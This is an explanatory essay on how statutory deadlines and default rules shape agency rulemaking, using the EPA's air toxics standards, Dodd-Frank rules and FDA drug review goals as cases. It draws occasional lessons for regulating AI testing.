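In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to write toxic air pollution standards for every major industry within ten years. If a standard was late, each plant in that industry would have to apply for its own permit. The EPA missed almost all of its deadlines, and in 2002 it rewrote the permit procedure so that tens of thousands of plants could wait. A court later cancelled three of the last standards the EPA finished, in whole or in part. The EPA published the final replacement in July 2026.

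### Seven pollutants in twenty years

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list the air pollutants it considered hazardous and limit each one, with an "ample margin of safety" for public health. By 1990 the agency had regulated seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's July 2002 report *Air Toxics*.

The EPA had to set a limit for a pollutant only after listing it, so it could avoid the work by not listing pollutants. After listing one, staff had to establish how much of it people could safely breathe. For many substances that cause cancer, scientists could not identify a safe amount, and a strict reading of the law might have required factories to stop emitting them altogether.

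### What Congress ordered in 1990

In November 1990 Congress rewrote section 112 of the Clean Air Act and listed 190 pollutants itself, including arsenic compounds and formaldehyde. (It removed one, hydrogen sulfide, a year later because it had been listed by clerical error.) The EPA had to identify the industries that emitted these pollutants and set standards for their major sources, meaning plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined.

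The EPA published its list of 174 industry categories in July 1992, eight months late. Congress had required standards for 40 categories by 15 November 1992, a quarter of the full list by November 1994, half by November 1997 and all by 15 November 2000. The EPA could largely choose which industries to regulate first. Its timetable came out in December 1993, more than a year late, and put only six categories in the first group and 87, half of the list, in the last.

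Congress also wrote a formula for the minimum standard, which lawyers call the floor. In an industry with 30 or more plants, the EPA averages the emissions of the best 12 percent for each pollutant, and every existing plant must do at least that well. In a smaller industry, it averages the best five. A new plant must match the best similar plant. The EPA then considers whether plants could meet an even stricter limit at a reasonable cost. It can use cost as a reason to stop at the floor, but not to set a weaker limit.

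Congress required the EPA to base its toxic air pollution standards on technology, as the EPA had already chosen to do for hazardous waste. Eight years after setting each standard, the EPA had to check whether the remaining emissions left the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, and tighten the standard if necessary.

### Permits plant by plant

The default is in section 112(j). Officials call it the "MACT hammer", after the standards' technical name, maximum achievable control technology. It works as follows:

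1. The EPA misses the date for a category, and 18 months pass.
2. Every major plant in the category must apply for a permit from its permitting authority, usually a state agency.
3. In the application, the plant has to work out what the best-performing similar plants achieve.
4. The authority checks that the application is complete and can allow up to six months for corrections.
5. The authority has 18 months to issue a permit, with limits equivalent to the ones the EPA should have set.
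6. A new plant must meet the limits immediately. An existing plant has up to three years.
7. If the EPA later issues its standard, the plant must eventually bring its permit into line, although the authority may keep any stricter limits of its own.

For a standard due in November 2000, plants would apply in May 2002 and states would issue permits by about November 2003. An existing plant might not have to cut its emissions until November 2006. This is a soft hammer, because a factory could keep operating as before while it did the paperwork, unlike a company facing the 1984 waste ban.

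Congress did not have to write any technical limits for this default, because the states would apply the same formula as the EPA. But the burden of the EPA's lateness fell on plants and states. Businesses estimated that a detailed application would cost each plant between $10,000 and $50,000. The EPA expected that about 84,000 plants would have to apply in 2002, so the Congressional Research Service put the total at $840 million to $4.2 billion. (The GAO later gave 84,000 as the number of major plants in the whole programme, so the estimate may be too high.) State officials would have had to review all the applications, and states could have set different limits for the same kind of plant.

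The EPA was spending only $17 million a year on writing the standards. For 2003 it asked Congress to cut that to $12 million, saying the work was winding down. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the EPA might also have expected states and industry to now do some of the work. When a default rule shifts an agency's work to others, the agency itself has little reason to hurry.

Issuing permits case by case might work better for AI than it did for factories, because so few companies train the most capable models that one federal office could review all their testing plans. The office would still need specialists to judge the plans, and it could apply a formula like section 112's only if developers already measured the same dangers in the same way.

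### How late the standards were

The EPA dropped some categories and merged others, which left 158. It covered them with 96 rules, the last of them in 2004. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) compared the rules with the statutory dates:

| Timing | Categories |
|---|---|
| On time or early | 4 |
| Up to one year late | 23 |
| One to two years late | 68 |
| More than two years late | 63 |

A senior EPA official told the GAO that the agency had never issued so many standards for one programme in so short a time. This was much better than its earlier record of regulating seven pollutants in twenty years, though Congress had also removed the hardest scientific question by switching to technology-based standards.

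The default probably helped too, because the EPA did worse on duties without one. The default, in section 112(j), covers only major plants. The EPA also had to write standards for 70 kinds of smaller sources, such as dry cleaners, by November 2000. By April 2006 it had finished 16 of those standards and five of the 21 risk reviews then due. In 2002 smaller sources emitted 30 percent of the country's toxic air pollution, compared with 20 percent from major plants.

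Other explanations are possible. EPA officials thought large plants posed the greatest risk, so the agency might have started with them anyway. The GAO found, however, that the EPA had no reliable data on how much its rules had reduced risk. Money was also short. The programme received 18 or 19 percent of the EPA's clean air funding each year from 2000 to 2003, but 12 percent in 2005.

### Moving the hammer date

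When standards due in 1994 and 1997 ran late, the EPA postponed the default by extending the application dates, because it expected to issue the standards very soon. It could not make that argument in early 2002, because standards for 56 categories were going to miss the next hammer date, 15 May 2002, and it did not expect to finish many of them until well afterwards.

Plants and state officials urged the EPA to finish the standards before the hammer date, which is the pressure a hammer is meant to create. But they also asked for more time to apply, which the EPA could grant much more easily. On 5 April 2002, 40 days before the hammer date, the EPA split the application into two parts. Plants still had to send in a short form identifying themselves by 15 May, but the detailed calculations were not due until 15 May 2004.

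The EPA originally proposed a six-month gap between the two parts. In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (2002), the agency explained that it now expected to issue every remaining standard before any state had to issue a permit, so the detailed applications would be wasted work. It conceded that plants did not need 24 months to prepare them.

The EPA based the delay on the wording of the statute, which requires plants to apply "beginning 18 months after" the missed date. It took "beginning" to mean that plants could start applying then and finish later. If Congress had written "no later than 18 months after", the agency's argument would have been much weaker. Under the new timetable, an existing plant might not have had to cut its emissions until November 2008, eight years after the EPA's own deadline.

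The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued 20 days later. In August the two sides provisionally agreed to cut the gap to 12 months. The EPA received 110 comments on that deal, and most opposed it. State permit offices objected along with industry, because the offices would have had to process applications they expected to throw away.

Organisations representing state and local governments suggested a better arrangement, which the EPA and the Sierra Club adopted in November 2002. The EPA agreed to a new deadline for each overdue standard, and the industry's detailed applications would be due 60 days after that deadline. Lime producers, for example, had to apply by 30 October 2003, but only if the EPA had not issued the lime standard by then. A separate consent decree bound the EPA to the new deadlines. The EPA wrote in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source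 Categories* (2003) that the "prompt and significant consequences" of missing a deadline would give it and everyone else new incentives to finish the standards.

The 2003 rule also closed a loophole. A plant that was unsure whether it belonged to a late category could ask its state to decide, and asking postponed its detailed application. The EPA believed that hundreds of these requests were pending and that many plants had filed them just to gain time. It required plants to refile them and explain what was still unclear.

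The settlement replaced one very large default, which nobody wanted to use, with a series of smaller ones, and the EPA finished the last standards the following year. This took a lawsuit because Congress had let the EPA write the procedure for this default, whereas it had fixed the last date of the 1984 waste ban in the statute.

### Three standards that failed in court

Environmental groups challenged several of the late standards. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on three of them within about three months.

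| Industry | Standard published | Ruling | What the court cancelled | Replacement published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick and ceramics kilns | May 2003 | 13 March 2007 | The whole standard | October 2015 |
| Industrial boilers | September 2004 | 8 June 2007 | The whole standard | March 2011, revised January 2013 |
| Plywood and similar products | July 2004 | 19 June 2007 | An exemption and a one-year extension; the EPA also had to add missing limits | July 2026 |

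**Brick and ceramics kilns.** For large existing brick kilns, the EPA first proposed a limit based on the cleanest ones, as the Clean Air Act's formula requires. Manufacturers objected that many kilns could not install the same equipment, in some cases because they had no sewer to take the wastewater. The EPA then left the cleanest kilns out of its ranking and based the limit on the next-best equipment. For new kilns, it used the highest emissions from any kiln with the chosen equipment, and it set no limit for several other types. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit noted that it had rejected the same reasoning in 2000 and 2001, in cases about cement plants and hazardous waste burners. The court wrote that the EPA "must obey the Clean Air Act as written by Congress" until Congress or a higher court changed the law.

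The EPA had also required ceramics kilns to burn clean fuels instead of meeting a numerical limit. The kilns already burned clean fuels, so the requirement was hollow by the test in section 1. The court rejected it too.

**Boilers.** Many factories burn waste to produce heat. Congress had set separate rules for waste incinerators, which it defined as units that burn "any" solid waste from businesses or the public, with four exceptions. The EPA added a fifth exception for units that recover energy, and regulated them as boilers. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that the word "any" did not allow the EPA's added exception. Thousands of units would have to move from the boiler standard to the incinerator standard, and the EPA would have to recalculate both, so the court cancelled both rules.

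The EPA had exempted plywood plants whose emissions it considered too low to harm anyone, starting with eight. Congress allowed an exemption for cancer-causing pollutants only if no plant in the category posed a cancer risk above one in a million. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a separate case with the same name, the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not avoid this requirement by creating a subcategory of low-risk plants. The court also cancelled a one-year extension of the compliance date, because Congress allowed no more than three years. After the brick ruling, the EPA had asked the court to send the case back so that it could add limits for pollutants it had left out.

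### The wait for replacements

The judges in the boiler case disagreed about whether a flawed rule should stay in force while the agency rewrites it. Judge Rogers wanted to keep the boiler standard in place to protect public health. Judge Randolph replied that an agency has no incentive to hurry if its unlawful rule remains in effect. Later cases do not settle the disagreement. The EPA took more than eight years to replace the brick standard, which the court had cancelled entirely, and 19 years to finish the plywood standard, although most of the old version still applied.

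In both industries, the EPA acted under pressure from the courts. The Sierra Club went back to court to force a new brick standard, according to the D.C. Circuit (2018), and the EPA proposed one in December 2014 after years of collecting data. For plywood, the EPA did not ask companies for the data it needed until October 2017, and it proposed the missing limits in 2023. A court then set a deadline of 30 June 2026, according to *PCWP MACT Updates Near Court-Ordered Deadline* from AWC, the wood products industry's trade association. The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), which sets limits for formaldehyde, mercury and other pollutants, appeared in the Federal Register six days after that date. Trinity Consultants' *EPA's Final PCWP NESHAP Rule* (2026) counts 219 plants under the rule, and existing ones have until July 2029 to comply, more than 28 years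 after the date Congress set for the original standard.

The permit default did not fill the gap automatically. Section 112(j) applies when the EPA misses its deadline for issuing a standard, but the EPA had issued these standards before a court found them unlawful. According to the consultancy ALL4, it was March 2010 before the EPA proposed a procedure for setting limits plant by plant when a court cancels an entire standard. By then, the brick kilns had spent three years without a federal toxic air standard. Congress could have avoided doubt about whether the default applied by using the "until a valid rule is in force" wording from section 1 and setting a deadline for replacing any standard that a court cancels.

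### Haste or a misreading of the law

The main errors in all three standards were legal, and most had little to do with a lack of time. The EPA first adopted its narrow definition of waste incineration in December 2000. It took the definition back to ask for public comments, then adopted substantially the same one in September 2005, nearly five years later. The plywood exemption was also deliberate. In each case the EPA was trying to spare plants a cost that the formula imposed. For brick kilns, it started with a stricter limit and loosened it after manufacturers complained.

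Time pressure is easier to see in the missing data. The EPA told the court that it could not calculate a limit for ceramics kilns because it had no measurements of their emissions, and that it did not know how much the type of clay affected emissions from brick kilns. In the boiler standard, it set numerical limits for only 25 combinations of boiler type and pollutant and required no reduction for the other 47.

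The two causes may also be linked. The D.C. Circuit first ruled out "no control" limits at the end of 2000, just after the final statutory deadline, when the EPA still had dozens of standards to write. To obey the ruling, the agency would have had to measure uncontrolled emissions in one industry after another. Officials facing a hammer date had a reason to keep their existing method and hope to defend it.

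The EPA had more than eight years to replace the brick standard, but environmental groups won in court again in 2018. According to Justia's summary of *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2018), the court rejected industry's complaints but upheld a challenge to acid gas limits that the EPA had based on health risk instead of technology.

The brick and boiler standards were late and failed in court, which is worse than any rating in section 1's table. Most of the other standards count as late. They did change industry's conduct. The EPA estimated that the first 21 standards would cost industry $780 million in 2000.

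If Congress required AI developers to match the industry's best safeguards, on the model of the EPA's waste standards, the requirement would lead to the same disputes as the brick standard. A developer would argue that it could not copy a rival's method because its models work differently, and the regulator would be tempted to leave that rival out of the comparison. Congress would need to say whether the regulator may exclude rivals for that reason.

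### Reviews and exemptions

The EPA has continued to miss its deadlines for reviewing the standards, and no default rule applies when it does. On 1 November 2021 it was working on 28 overdue reviews. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the agency had started 25 of them because of court orders, consent decrees or the Inspector General's recommendations. It also found that the EPA had no strategy for catching up and had never worked out how many staff the reviews required.

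Plants may not have to obey the result of a review even after it is finished. Section 112 lets the president exempt any plant for up to two years if the technology it needs is not available and the exemption serves national security. The president can renew the exemption any number of times. President Trump exempted dozens of coal power plants in April 2025. In July he exempted more coal plants, along with chemical factories, companies that sterilise medical equipment, and processors of taconite, a type of iron ore. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the technology was already in use.

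These exemptions applied to stricter limits that the EPA had adopted in 2024, so the plants still had to meet the older ones. Years earlier, companies had paid for and installed the equipment to meet the older limits, so they had less to gain from an exemption from those limits. The new limits were more vulnerable because most plants had not yet had to comply with them.

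## Mortgage rules and debit card fees after the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress combined several approaches to getting rules written in the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010. The act set strict duties for mortgage lenders that would take effect on a fixed date if regulators had written no rules by then. It also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to limit the fees banks collect on debit card payments, but gave no figure. A third provision ordered regulators to write a rule on bankers' pay within nine months.

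| | Mortgages | Debit card fees | Executive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule due | 21 January 2013 | 21 April 2011 | 21 April 2011 |
| What applied without a rule | Detailed lending duties | From July 2011, a general duty to keep fees "reasonable and proportional" | Nothing |
| Main rule issued | 10 January 2013 | 29 June 2011 | Never |
| Lawsuits against the rule | None, according to Lipton | Two rounds, the second still going | No rule to challenge |

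### The mortgage clause

Before the crisis, many lenders gave people mortgages without checking their income. Dodd-Frank requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment, based on documents, that the borrower can repay. Congress also defined a "qualified mortgage", a simpler loan that lenders can presume meets this duty, and limited the upfront charges on it to 3 percent of the loan. A lender that breaches the duty can owe damages, and a borrower facing foreclosure can use the breach as a defence.

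Congress left the details to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and let it depart from parts of the statutory standard. The agency had 18 months to write the rules, starting from the day it opened, 21 July 2011. Any section of the mortgage title that still lacked a required rule on 21 January 2013 would take effect that day as Congress had written it. The Treasury Secretary chose the opening date, but the act limited how late it could be, so officials could not postpone the deadline indefinitely by delaying the opening.

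The CFPB also had to put its rules into effect within a year of issuing them. Lipton points out that this stopped the industry from lobbying for endless extensions. The bureau issued its central rule 11 days before it was due, and lenders had to comply from 10 January 2014. The bureau had a head start because the Federal Reserve had published a draft in May 2011 before handing over the work.

Lenders could have kept lending under the default, but it alarmed them because they would have had to guess which checks a judge would accept years later, when a borrower had stopped paying. Vague wording usually weakens a default, but this one carried heavy liability, so lenders badly wanted an official definition of a safe loan.

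### What lenders' comments changed

Lenders sent the bureau large amounts of data, and some of their comments changed the final rule. Lipton's example is small loans. Processing a mortgage costs a lender about the same whatever the size of the loan, so a 3 percent limit on charges is hardest to meet on the smallest loans. Lenders warned that they would charge these borrowers more or turn them away, and asked the bureau not to count the charges on small loans at all.

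The bureau refused but raised the limits for smaller loans. On a $50,000 loan, a lender could charge 5 percent, or $2,500, instead of the $1,500 allowed under the basic limit. The default was only part of the reason for this compromise, because Congress had already told the bureau to adjust the limit for smaller loans. The comments helped the bureau choose the numbers.

The mortgage rules were workable by section 1's test. They were on time, they have lasted with amendments, and lenders must now document information they once ignored.

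### A fee cap without a number

When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. The Durbin Amendment requires these fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the cost to the customer's bank. Congress had this requirement take effect in July 2011 whether or not the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had finished its rule, so in a sense the debit card provision had a default too. But the wording didn't make clear whether a 30-cent fee, for example, was legal.

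The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction in December 2010. Its final rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, and another cent for banks that met fraud-prevention standards. A bank that met those standards could therefore collect 24 cents on a $40 purchase. The Fed issued the rule about ten weeks late, a short delay for a rule of this kind.

The cap cut debit card fees substantially, though by less than the Fed's first proposal would have. According to the Fed's surveys, the average fee was about 44 cents in 2009 and about 24 cents for the larger banks once the cap applied. Lipton calls the cap essentially meaningless and says it was far above any fee in the market, but that can't be right, because Lipton also writes in the same essay that cancelling the cap would send fees much higher.

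### Two rounds of lawsuits

Merchants thought the 21-cent cap was too high, and several of their trade associations sued. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld the cap as a permissible reading of the statute but sent part of the case back. The Fed gave a further explanation, and the two sides agreed to end the suit, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

In 2021 two North Dakota trade associations sued over the same rule. The Fed argued that they had missed the six-year limit for challenging it, and Corner Post, a truck stop that had opened in 2018, then joined the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the six years start when a rule first harms the plaintiff, so Corner Post had sued in time.

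The dispute was then over which costs a bank may recover. Congress told the Fed to consider the "incremental cost" of authorising, clearing and settling a particular payment, and to exclude costs that are not specific to any payment. The Fed decided that some costs fit neither category and let banks recover some of them. In August 2025 Dan Traynor, a federal judge in North Dakota, held that Congress had not allowed this and vacated the rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule*, 2025). He kept the cap in place during the appeal to avoid, in the words of his order, a "completely unregulated market" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

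On 26 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit agreed with Traynor. All three judges held that the Fed must rewrite the rule, partly because it lets banks collect the same basic charge on every payment, whatever the payment costs them. The Fed had argued that a fee tailored to each transaction would be too complicated. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that the decision will not take effect until the Fed has had a chance to appeal further, so banks can still charge fees up to the 2011 cap.

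A judge in Kentucky upheld the same rule in 2025, and the Sixth Circuit heard the appeal on 22 October 2026. If it also sides with the Fed, the Supreme Court is more likely to settle the question, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). In 2014 the D.C. Circuit could defer to the Fed's reading of the statute, but courts no longer can. The Kentucky ruling shows that judges still disagree about what the statute means.

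In February 2026, Senator Dick Durbin filed a brief supporting Traynor's ruling, which held that the cap was higher than the amendment intended (Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin Files Amicus Brief In Support Of The U.S. District Court* (2026)). The brief would have been unnecessary if the statute had set the cap as a number.

If the Eighth Circuit's decision stands, the rule will fall under "rushed" in section 1's table, although haste had little to do with the outcome. The Fed chose its reading of the statute deliberately and defended it for 15 years.

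### The executive pay rule

Dodd-Frank also required regulators to restrict pay schemes that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. Six agencies had to write the rule together by 21 April 2011. Four of them published another proposal in May 2024, and Lipton cites the unfinished rule as an example of what happens without a hammer. Banks can keep paying bonuses until the rule is finished, so they have no reason to help finish it.

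The debit card rule had the same nine-month deadline and no useful default either, yet the Fed finished it in eleven months. A single agency with the staff and the will can act quickly without a default to force it. When six agencies must agree, any one can hold up the rest, and a new president can replace the people who had agreed. Congress might have overcome this with a default, such as a rule requiring large banks to hold back half of each senior executive's bonus for three years, which would apply until the agencies agreed on something else.

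### How a default changes who sues

Lipton, who works on financial regulation at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, attributes the difference between mortgages and debit cards to what each industry could gain in court. A mortgage lender that got the CFPB's rule overturned might have faced the stricter duties in the statute. Banks that got the debit card cap overturned would have been almost free to charge what they liked. Lipton suggests that the Fed may have raised its cap from 12 to 21 cents because it feared such a suit. A default also gives judges a standard for judging an agency's rule, and it can divide a trade association if some members prefer the rule to the default.

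In Lipton's view, if Congress had capped debit card fees at 10 cents until the Fed set another figure, the Fed would have felt no pressure to please the banks, and a successful lawsuit by either side would have left the 10-cent cap in place.

This is persuasive about the banks, but merchants brought both lawsuits over the debit card rule. A 10-cent default would have given merchants even more reason to sue, because getting a court to cancel any higher cap would have brought back the 10-cent limit. They might also have hoped that the Fed never finished its rule. So a strict default changes who wants to sue, but may not reduce the number of lawsuits. It does ensure that a limit applies while they go on. Lipton seems to accept this, and advises public interest groups to challenge existing rules that are weaker than the statutory default.

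Traynor's order shows that even without a default rule, a judge can sometimes prevent a gap temporarily by leaving the old rule in place during an appeal. But merchants must then keep paying fees under a cap that two courts have found unlawful, and another judge might refuse a stay.

Credit card late fees are a harder case for the theory. In 2009 Congress required them to be "reasonable and proportional" and listed criteria for judging them, which Lipton counts as a hammer. In 2010 the Fed set safe harbour fees, which regulators presume to be legal, at $25 for a first late payment and $35 for later ones, and card companies all seem to have adopted them. In 2024 the CFPB cut the safe harbour to $8 for most late fees, and the industry sued and won an injunction in Texas. The statutory standard did not deter the companies from suing, because blocking the new rule let them go back to the old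 safe harbour.

Lipton proposes that the agency first revoke the generous rule, so that the strict statutory standard applies, and then write a new one. Companies would fight the revocation too, but Lipton expects them to find that harder.

### Were mortgages simply easier?

Mortgage lenders were in a weak position in 2010 because reckless lending had just helped to cause a financial crisis, and few people in Congress wanted to defend it. By 2013 lenders had already stopped making most of the loans that the new duties targeted, so they lost little business to the rule. Debit card fees had caused no crisis, and they set banks against merchants, two well-organised industries. Any figure the Fed chose would have given one side or the other a reason to object, whereas mortgage borrowers have no lobby as strong as the merchants'.

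The CFPB's rule was also fairly mild. For several years it treated most loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy as qualified mortgages. These two government-backed companies were buying a large share of mortgages, so lenders could mostly continue lending as they had in 2013.

When a lawsuit later threatened the CFPB's existence, mortgage industry groups defended the rules, warning the Supreme Court of "catastrophic consequences" if they were struck down. Lipton takes this as evidence that the default produced a rule the industry could accept. But banks have defended the debit card cap just as firmly, and it had no such default. In January 2026 their trade associations told the Eighth Circuit that a lower cap would fall below most banks' costs and put their members at "significant risk", according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit receives amicus brief from banking trade associations on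 Regulation II* (2026). Firms tend to defend a rule if they expect a worse one to replace it.

The same Congress wrote all three provisions in one law, so the comparison holds some things constant. But it can't separate the effect of the default from the effects of the crisis, the mildness of the rule, or a new agency's eagerness to prove itself. The evidence that a default gets firms to negotiate is fairly good, and it fits the FDA's experience with food labels, where Magill found that a default rule strengthened the agency. Only one case suggests that a default keeps rules out of court, and the late fees are evidence against it.

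### Defaults and floors

In *Legislating for the Future* (2025), a law review article that Lipton draws on, Jonathan Gould and Rory Van Loo also use the mortgage provisions to illustrate the benefits of strong statutory defaults. They discuss regulatory minimums, or floors, as another design. An agency can replace a default with a weaker rule, but it can only make a floor stricter.

A floor protects better than a default against an agency that doesn't want to regulate. A CFPB run by opponents of the mortgage duties could have met its deadline with a rule full of exceptions, and the default would never have applied. Lipton thinks Congress should set a floor wherever it can agree on one, but expects agreement to be harder than on a default. Supporters of a default can tell doubtful colleagues that the agency can soften it later, which it can't do with a floor.

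Congress can also combine the two by fixing a few duties that no regulator may remove and adding a stricter default that the regulator may replace with a better-designed rule. Sylvester's worry that legislators write bad technical rules would then apply mainly to the fixed duties, which can be brief.

### What this means for AI testing

Lipton writes that Congress will be tempted to leave the difficult decisions on AI and privacy to agencies, and warns that without a default rule the result may be almost no regulation. The two Dodd-Frank provisions suggest how to word such a default. A law requiring developers to run "reasonable" tests from 2028 would resemble the debit card provision, and courts might still be arguing about it in 2040. Congress could instead prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model until an outside tester has measured how much the model helps with biological weapons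 and reported the result to the government. Like the mortgage duty, this rule would leave hard questions about method, and developers would want official answers.

The incentives would differ from those in the debit card case, because AI has no equivalent of the merchants. If a regulator replaced a strict default with a weak standard, developers would be content, and safety groups might be unable to show the injury required to sue. A floor on how weak the standard could be would therefore matter more for AI than it did for card fees.

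The Corner Post decision creates another risk, because a company founded in 2035 could challenge an evaluation standard from 2028 as soon as the standard affected it. Congress can prevent this by setting a short time limit for lawsuits in the AI law, like the 60-day limit in the Clean Air Act. The "until a valid rule is in force" wording from section 1 would also help, because a court might cancel the standard many years after the original deadline.

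## Review clocks for new drugs and new chemicals

Congress can also require an agency to review each product by its own deadline. The FDA does this for new drugs and the EPA for new chemicals, and a government office would do it for AI models if a law required a test before release. The law has to specify whether a product waits or goes on sale when the agency is late. Drugs have had to wait since 1962, when Congress ended a system that let a new drug go on sale if the FDA hadn't objected within a set time. New chemicals could go ahead by default until 2016, but since then they have had to wait too, usually for much longer than the law allows.

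### Fees in return for speed

In the 1980s drug companies and patients complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about its refusals. The average review lasted 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the FDA promised faster decisions in return. It set a goal of 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which are those that treat conditions with no good treatment or that improve significantly on existing treatments. A 1997 law cut the standard goal to ten months. The FDA has to meet the goal for 90 percent of applications.

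If the FDA misses a review goal, the drug still can't go on sale, and the company can't sue because no law obliges the FDA to meet the goal. But the FDA risks losing money. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that poor performance could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

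This penalty works only until the date passes. After that, the drug can no longer count towards the year's 90 percent, so reviewers have more reason to turn to applications they can still finish on time. Any decision made on time counts towards the goals, including a rejection, which often just sends the work back to the company.

The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews. The average review time had fallen to 19 months by 2001, which was still well above the goals, partly because the average includes drugs that the FDA turned down once and reviewed again. Since the FDA gained the staff and the goals together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the goals alone.

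### Approvals just before the date

Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether the review goals affected the timing of FDA approvals. For each month of a review, they estimated the probability that a drug still awaiting a decision would be approved that month. They controlled for FDA staff size and for differences between the 50 largest companies.

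The approval rate for priority drugs peaked sharply in the sixth month. Relative to the study's baseline, it was eight times the rate in the fourth month and almost twelve times the rate in the eighth. Before the 1992 law, the rate in the sixth month was lower than in either of those months. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month while the goal was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened the goal. It is hard to explain that shift by anything other than the change in the goal.

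### Whether the rush made drugs less safe

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the goal date were more likely to have severe safety problems later. They counted a drug as having such a problem if the company withdrew it for safety reasons or the FDA later added a "black box", its strongest label warning. By their first count, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

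The FDA challenged the data in a letter to the journal, in which its economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues pointed out mistakes. Carpenter admitted having left out four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them, and released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 percent had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

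These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so four or five missed warnings matter a great deal. They account for most of the change in the second group.

The 2012 study added more drugs, for a total of 337, and more measures of harm. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the goal date with the rest, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of similar drugs and the company's number of previous approvals. The near-deadline drugs drew more safety alerts and had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain, since the standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32.

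Carpenter and colleagues think the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that expert committees reviewed fewer drugs before approval after the review goals were introduced, but found only weak evidence that drugs approved near the deadline received less outside advice than other drugs of the same period.

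Another possible explanation is that reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so those still under review in month ten may be the doubtful ones, which would cause more problems whenever they were approved. Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. This reduces the problem but can't remove it, because reviewers know things about a drug that no database records.

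Later studies reached a different conclusion. Schick, Miller, Lanthier, Nardinelli and other FDA staff (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. By July 2016, companies had withdrawn 11 of them for safety reasons and 30 had gained a black box warning. The study found no link between the timing of a review and either outcome. Priority drugs had about 3.5 times the risk of a later warning, which the staff attributed to doctors accepting more risk in drugs for serious illnesses (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). The staff concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen these problems.

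Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found the opposite in 222 products approved from 2001 to 2010. Near-deadline approvals had a rate of later safety events 1.9 times that of other approvals. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. The FDA staff looked only at withdrawals and black box warnings for conventional drugs. Downing and colleagues also included biological medicines and the FDA's public safety notices, which are much milder signals than withdrawals and made up almost half of their 123 events.

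Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later problems as drugs with longer reviews, so speed in itself doesn't seem to be the danger. This result is consistent with last-minute rushing causing the problems, but equally consistent with the easy-drug explanation.

The FDA's review goals almost certainly affected the timing of its approvals, and they may have let through some drugs that needed a better label or a longer review. Staff also hurry without official goals. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before big national holidays in six jurisdictions with different review targets. December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals, compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved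 in these surges had more reports of harm afterwards, including deaths.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that this rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a useful drug sooner, so the net effect is unknown. Removing the goals would not end the rush if reviewers hurry to finish work before Christmas anyway. Spreading due dates evenly over the year might help more. The study also suggests re-examining drugs approved in the busiest weeks, which might help too.

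### Chemicals that went ahead by default

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review by up to another 90 days. If it took no action by the deadline, the company could start production. This approval by default left the EPA to do all the work of stopping a dangerous chemical. The agency often had little information to work with, because the act did not require companies to test a chemical before notifying it.

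Under that system, the EPA made a risk determination for about 20 percent of new chemicals, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80 percent from further review and let them go to market, so it can have formally restricted at most about a fifth of new chemicals.

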